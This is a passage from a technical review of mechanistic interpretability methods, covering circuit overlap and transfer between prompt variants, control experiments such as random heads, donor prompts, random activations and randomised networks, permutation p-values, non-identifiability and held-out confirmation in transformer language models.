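Rai and colleagues also tested whether clustering could recover these differences without labels. They recorded which connections mattered on each prompt, compressed each record to 20 numbers and grouped similar prompts. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. They then tested each cluster's circuit on held-out prompts. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups of prompts showed a split in two of the seven. On the other pairs, the clusters were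 not consistently better than random groups, so clustering found only the clearest differences.

### Evidence that different-looking circuits do the same job

Two circuits can overlap very little and still produce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that avoided the connections of one they had already found. Both circuits chose the right name every time, though the Jaccard index between them was only 0.041.

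Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this more systematically by changing the words in a prompt without changing its structure. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words that ended by repeating the first five, and the model had to predict the word that had followed them the first time. Each of four conditions used words from a different frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth, the control, used a natural mix. With three datasets per condition and five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

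They then measured whether the connections found with one band helped on the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added the extra connections from one band, and recorded the gain in accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
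| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and only 0.385 for two from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the circuit-finding procedure, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The extra connections also helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own.

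Those percentages may be less impressive than they look. The paper defines the extra connections as those found in only one condition, but the gains equal the whole difference between the common core and the full circuits. The extra connections therefore seem to include some that several bands share, and we would expect those shared connections to help on several bands.

A larger core, made up of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. Connections found in only one or two conditions therefore added little to performance beyond this core.

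The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same for swaps within a band and across bands. This test doesn't depend on a circuit-finding method. However, the reported swaps were within three layers of the end in all four models. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the test gives little evidence of how the model computed it.

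#### Checking that the test can fail

To check that the test could detect failed transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table.

Of ten models, seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers, while the memorised table depended on MLPs. When the researchers ran their usual analysis on those six, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to new datasets. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the extra connections from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule.

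So the analysis can detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct. Two templates that use the same heads in slightly different ways would be much harder to tell apart, and the control doesn't show whether the analysis would detect the difference.

### How the unit of analysis changes the answer

Whether similar prompts appear to use the same circuit also depends on what the researcher counts as a part of the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models, once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons.

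They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for the task. They measured specificity as how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's.

| Unit | Consistency across examples | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
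| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

These figures use EAP-IG and circuits containing the top 10% of units. Examples seem to share a mechanism when the units are heads and MLPs, even across different tasks, but their mechanisms look distinct when the units are neurons, even within the same task.

The first row is limited evidence about attention heads because MLPs made up a large part of many of these circuits, and more than 90% of the circuits' components in the two Gemma 2 models. The result also depends on the scoring method. When EAP-IG and a second method, RelP, were applied to the same task, their circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so any comparison between prompt groups should use the same method.

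### The cross-transfer test

To find out whether two groups of prompts use different mechanisms, a researcher can take the heads found on one group and test them on the other. For attention heads, the test could work like this:

1. Divide each group of prompts into a discovery half and a test half.
2. Rank the heads on each discovery half and select the same number from each group.
3. On each test half, restore the group's own set of heads in the corrupted run and measure the joint relative effect. Then do the same with the other group's set.
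4. Subtract the second effect from the first, with a paired bootstrap interval for the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with noising. Then repeat them with a random set of the same size and a set found on an unrelated task.

Suppose each group's own set of heads closes 0.78 of the gap. If the other group's set closes 0.75, the two sets have nearly the same effect, even if they contain different heads. If each set closes only 0.30 for the other group, different mechanisms are the better explanation. If a set from an unrelated task also closes 0.75, the sets consist of heads the model needs for almost everything, and the test can't show whether the two groups share a mechanism.

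The result of this test depends on the number of heads in each set. With one head per set, the test only repeats the first table in this section, where A closes 0.12 of the gap on the second template and B closes 0.26. With three heads, both templates would probably select A, B and C, and the transfer would succeed because the sets are identical. The most informative sets include the heads that A or B works with but still differ between the templates. Reporting results for several sizes guards against choosing one that gives the desired result.

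The sets should also be the same size, because a larger set has an advantage. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while those found with more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, where rare words didn't consistently produce larger circuits.

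#### What the test can miss

Transfer can succeed even when the mechanisms differ. A head may act at one token in the first template and at a different token in the second. If the researcher patches it at every token, the transfer succeeds and the researcher won't see the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, which kept or removed each connection at all tokens together.

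The information a head receives may also differ, as it did between the IOI clusters. Restoring a head's clean output doesn't show what caused that output, so the researcher would have to trace or patch the head's inputs separately to detect such a difference.

Patching whole heads also makes transfer easier than patching individual connections, because restoring a head affects everything that reads from it. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, keeping all outgoing connections from the components in the common core raised the core's accuracy by 22–85 percentage points. A shared set of heads can therefore work on both templates even if the templates use different connections between those heads.

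The test can also miss small differences. The circuits for different word frequencies were slightly more accurate on their own frequency band, by 1.6–2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed activations with zeros, which they take as a sign that the original type of ablation had caused it. But zero ablation also left the three larger models with near-chance accuracy, where an advantage would be hard to detect.

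Finally, the heads used for the test may come from a mixed group. If each template contains two mechanisms, each set of heads can include parts of both mechanisms, as the circuit for addition and entity binding did, and both sets would then transfer. It's best to start with groups as narrow as the data allow and merge them only after their sets of heads transfer in both directions.

### How far the studies conflict

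The studies seem to disagree about whether a model uses one mechanism for a task, but they changed different things and measured different units.

| Study | What varied between prompts | Unit | Was transfer tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Template and language | Signals into heads | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Template | Connections | One pair of prompts |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | Connections | 136 pairs of variants |
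| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Connections | All frequency bands |
| Li and Subramani | Individual examples | Heads and MLPs, or neurons | Only between tasks |

The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Sequence completion also asks the model to continue a repeated sequence, and all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions, much like the circuits for different word frequencies. The results on subject-verb agreement are also compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the nouns within one sentence pattern, while Wu and colleagues changed the pattern itself. A model could easily use one mechanism for both rare and common nouns but another for a different sentence pattern.

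The main disagreement is over what low overlap means. Wu and colleagues treat it as evidence that the model uses different algorithms, and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because there are endless templates. The word-frequency study shows that low overlap is not enough to conclude that the algorithms differ. The variant pairs also support this. Their median Jaccard index was almost the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) as for pairs that transferred in only one (0.55), though it was lower for the seven that failed in both (0.45).

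Wu and colleagues report one failure of transfer. They took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model assigned the right verb form 0.120 more probability than the wrong one, and that prompt's own circuit assigned it 0.072 more. The transferred circuit assigned the wrong form 0.224 more. When they applied the second prompt's circuit to the first prompt, the right form led by 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model. Transfer failed in only one direction between two individual prompts, so this result can't settle whether the two template groups use different mechanisms. The direct test would be to find a circuit for each group and apply it to new prompts from the other.

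## Running controls and confirming the result on new prompts

If heads A, B and C contribute separately, restoring all three closes about 0.55 of the clean-corrupted gap. That figure means little without a comparison. For instance, restoring all 144 heads at every token always closes the whole gap on an IOI pair, even in a network with random weights, because both prompts end in the same token and only attention heads can carry the difference between them to that position.

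Controls provide the comparison. Each one changes a single part of the experiment:

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Which heads receive the patch | Any heads at that depth would do |
| Donor prompt with other tokens | The words in the prompt that supplies the activations | The patch only copies particular words |
| Random activations | The contents of the patch | Any disturbance of these heads has this effect |
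| Randomised network | The trained weights | The method finds the same thing in an untrained network |

For three of these controls, the original result should be clearly larger than the control result. For the donor control, an effect that persists when the words change supports the original result, because it shows that the patch carries more than those words.

### Random sets of heads

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option when the prompt adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) restored heads at the final token to their values without the hint and measured the share of switched answers that returned to the correct option.

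| Model | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Random sets, average | 0.02–0.05 | 0.03–0.08 |

The average score for random sets doesn't show how much they differ. In these four models, the researchers drew a new random set for every item, which blends good sets with bad ones. In a fifth model, Gemma-2-2b, they kept each of 30 random seven-head sets fixed across all items. The mean was only 0.04, but the best set reached 0.29. The seven chosen heads scored 0.89 on the same items, far above the best random set. A chosen set that scored 0.25 would have been well above the mean, yet at least one random set would have beaten it.

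Random sets should match the chosen heads in layer as well as number, because a head's depth affects what it can do. In Gemma-2-2b, restoring three early heads from the circuit reversed 17 of 76 switched answers, while restoring three random heads from the circuit's layers reversed 10. If A and B are in layer 9 of GPT-2 small and C is in layer 10, only 495 matched sets avoid all three, so a researcher could test every one.

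Which heads the random sets may include also matters. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between two training stages of the same model. The swap transferred 61–73% of the difference in how strongly the two stages followed hints. In Tulu, one of the two model families, some random sets of six layers transferred just as much, 63–74%, but those sets included layer 17, which contains an important head from the circuit.

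The result did not meet the researchers' preset rule that the middle layers should transfer more than twice as much as any control. They then drew 20 new control sets for each family, avoiding layers with a known role, and all of them transferred less than 30%. Both comparisons are useful, but the new one tests only whether layers with no known role would transfer as much as the middle layers.

### Turning random sets into a p-value

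To calculate a p-value, the researcher measures the chosen heads and many random sets on the same prompts, then counts how many random sets do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

If one of 100 random sets matches the 0.55 of heads A, B and C, p is 2/101, or about 0.02. Both counts include an added 1 because the chosen set is itself one of the possible draws, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.17 with five. Gupta and colleagues used five when they tested free-form answers in Gemma-2-2b. The chosen heads reversed 15.6% of the switched answers and the random sets reversed 1.3–7.1%, but p could not fall below 0.17 with so few sets.

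These prompts must be different from the ones used to choose the heads, or selection bias alone will usually put the chosen heads ahead.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a higher bar for whole circuits. Their test asks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. They also tested three ideal properties:

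- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score has no relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing an irrelevant connection added at random.

Two circuits compiled from hand-written programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Yet the IOI circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. It isn't a complete or minimal account, though, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect.

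They also warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it. When they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, much like the earlier comparison between noising 26 heads and all 144. This didn't happen when they replaced the activations with zeros.

None of these p-values says whether A matters more than B, which still depends on the paired gap.

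### Changing the contents of the patch

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied how models learn a simple rule from examples. In one version, each example has three tokens and the third repeats the first, and the model has to complete a new example. With one example in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B was right 16.5% of the time. Patching in the circuit's activations from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 87.5%.

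Wessel ran two controls. One patched the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The other patched the original heads, but with activations from a donor prompt that had the same rule and entirely different tokens. The table shows accuracy for the circuit's middle stage, the heads thought to carry the rule.

| Model | No patch | Matching donor | Donor with other tokens | Random heads |
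|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, changing the tokens made no difference, so these heads seem to carry the rule independently of particular words. In Gemma and Qwen, patching from the new donor preserved 69% and 52% of the improvement, respectively, which suggests that the heads also carry some information about the words. Patching random heads raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points, so part of its 23.5-point gain may not come from the circuit. The paper reports only one random-head figure for each case, so we can't tell how much the effect varies between random sets.

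The donor control can also separate two heads with similar scores. On IOI, a researcher could take the clean activations from a prompt with the same structure but two new names. A head that signals which position holds the repeated name could still help, but a head that writes "Mary" to the output on the original prompt would now write a name that is irrelevant to the metric. If head A's effect survives and head B's disappears, the two heads probably do different jobs.

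#### Random activations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) compared two prompts on 32 arithmetic word problems, one that led Qwen2.5-0.5B to reason step by step and one that led it to answer directly. They copied head outputs from the reasoning run into the direct-answer run and chose the heads that moved the model's output closest to its output in the reasoning run.

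The control experiment patched random numbers into each head, chose the best heads by the same kind of ranking, and patched those heads together. This didn't reproduce the shift. Repeating the selection is good design because it gives the random activations the same chance to look good by luck as the real ones.

They then set the chosen heads to zero while the model reasoned step by step:

| Heads set to zero | Problems solved, out of 32 |
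|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Chosen with real activations | 0 |
| Chosen with random activations | 4 |
| Picked at random | 12 |

The chosen heads did much more damage than heads picked at random. The evidence that they did more damage than the stricter control, heads chosen with random activations, is weaker, since a difference of four problems gives p = 0.125 in an exact paired test. When the model answered directly, the control heads did slightly more damage, leaving 2 problems solved instead of 4. Dura and colleagues point out that their control can pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. This makes the comparison demanding, and 32 problems are too few to show a clear difference.

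Random activations should also be about as large as the real ones, but matching their size may not be enough if the real patch is unusually strong. Wessel added a strongly scaled vector built from the circuit's outputs, which raised accuracy on a second rule from 11% to 88.5%. A random vector of the same length reduced it to 0.5%. This rules out the possibility that any vector of that size would help, but the control is easy to outperform because it breaks the model.

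### Running the analysis on a randomised network

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs the same kind of check, in which researchers run the full analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism and see whether the analysis still finds one.

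Its main test is to randomise a network's weights many times and repeat the analysis on each version. The p-value formula is the same as before, with randomised networks in place of random head sets. One experiment used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT.

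A randomised network can do this well because random layers scramble the input without erasing it. "Wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activations, and the probe learns from labelled examples which is which. A probe that beats chance therefore shows only that the information is present, which is unsurprising when the input contains the words themselves. To show that training added something, the probe must do better on the trained network than on the randomised one. Only BERT's middle layers passed this test for identifying parts of speech.

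A fully randomised network can't do the task, so in a patching experiment its average clean-corrupted gap will be too close to zero to give meaningful relative effects. The researcher can compare effects in logits instead, but the trained model's effects will often be much larger than the random network's. Resetting only one block of layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, gives a harder test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting which version was used, because each control addresses a different question.

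### When several explanations fit equally well

The paper separates four kinds of failure. The examples for heads A and B are invented.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data or settings, or lacks a needed correction | 50 prompts are too few to order A and B |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | No small set of whole heads reproduces the behaviour |
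| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A alone and B alone both restore the answer |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about | A large denoising effect is presented as proof that A is necessary |

Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and controls catch many mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data can't solve it. Its simplest example is an OR gate in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1. Explanations that include only A, only B, or both all predict every ordinary output correctly. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't resolve this, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

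A new intervention can distinguish between the explanations. If the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1. The explanation with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves the one with both components.

Once the measurement is fixed, patching head A has a well-defined numerical effect. But that effect isn't enough to establish that the mechanism is located in A if another head could perform the same function.

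Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for competing explanations in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that did this perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two possible algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them, finding 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

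As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and no trained network had exactly one explanation.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for a task like IOI. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a sub-network can pass without reproducing much behaviour. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations. But a language model has vastly more sub-networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the result may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who claims this would have to show why the problem disappears.

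They also discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. That is reasonable if the researcher says which interventions the explanation covers. Suppose heads A and B can each restore the answer alone. The explanation "A does the job" correctly predicts that restoring A will work, which may be all that someone needs to steer the model. It also predicts that removing A will break the answer, which is wrong because B is still there. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know about both heads.

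A researcher can test an explanation by writing down what it predicts for an untried intervention, such as noising A and B together, and then running that intervention. If several explanations fit the result, the report should give all of them.

### Confirming the result on new prompts

The final check repeats the main measurement on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads:

1. Split the prompts into two halves before patching anything. If the claim is about the task in general, put all prompts from a template in the same half.
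2. Use the first half to choose the heads, the size of the set and the measurement settings.
3. On the second half, measure the chosen heads' joint effect in both patching directions, and compare it with matched random sets.
4. Measure the gap between A and B on the second half too, with a paired interval.
5. Report the result even if it is disappointing. Once the second half has influenced the choice of heads, a new confirmation needs new prompts.

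In the invented example, each half has 25 prompts. If the three heads contribute separately and their effects are uncorrelated, an estimated joint effect of 0.55 would have a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.62, which is enough to confirm that the group matters. An estimated gap of 0.02 between A and B would have an interval of about −0.04 to 0.08, so the same prompts can't confirm their order. A would lead B again about 76% of the time if the true gap were 0.02 and 50% of the time if there were no gap, so seeing A ahead in both halves is weak evidence that its effect is larger.

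When the prompts used to choose heads overlap with those used to test them, the result can be too easy to confirm. In the study of hints, two of every ten Llama test items had also been used to choose the heads, and some questions appeared in both sets with different kinds of hint. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, choosing heads with three kinds of hint and testing them on the fourth. The heads reversed 81–98% of the switched answers in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1–6% for random sets of heads.

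The confirmation data also need controls. For the seven heads in Gemma-2-2b, the score fell only slightly on new items, from 0.89 to 0.80. The researchers tested only one random set of heads on those items. It scored 0, which is encouraging, but with one random set the p-value can't be lower than 0.5.

### What to report

To judge a near-tie, a reader needs:

- the exact claim: that A matters more than B, that their effects are equal within a stated margin, or that both belong to an important group
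- the model, number format, corruption, metric, token positions, patching direction and averaging method, and whether the scores are exact or approximate
- the number of prompts and templates, and the rule for removing any pairs
- each head's effect and the paired interval for every gap discussed, preferably with the effects on individual prompts
- the number of heads compared, how the researcher chose the tied ones, and any correction for multiple comparisons
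- the joint effect and interaction under both noising and denoising, with a check for backup heads
- the results for each template or other group of prompts
- the controls, including how many random sets there were, how they matched the chosen heads, which heads they excluded, and their full range of scores
- the results on new prompts, and any overlap with the prompts used for selection
- the explanations that still fit
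- any rules set in advance, including those the result failed. Gupta and colleagues report, for example, that their heads reversed 44% of one kind of error in Llama, short of the 50% they had required.
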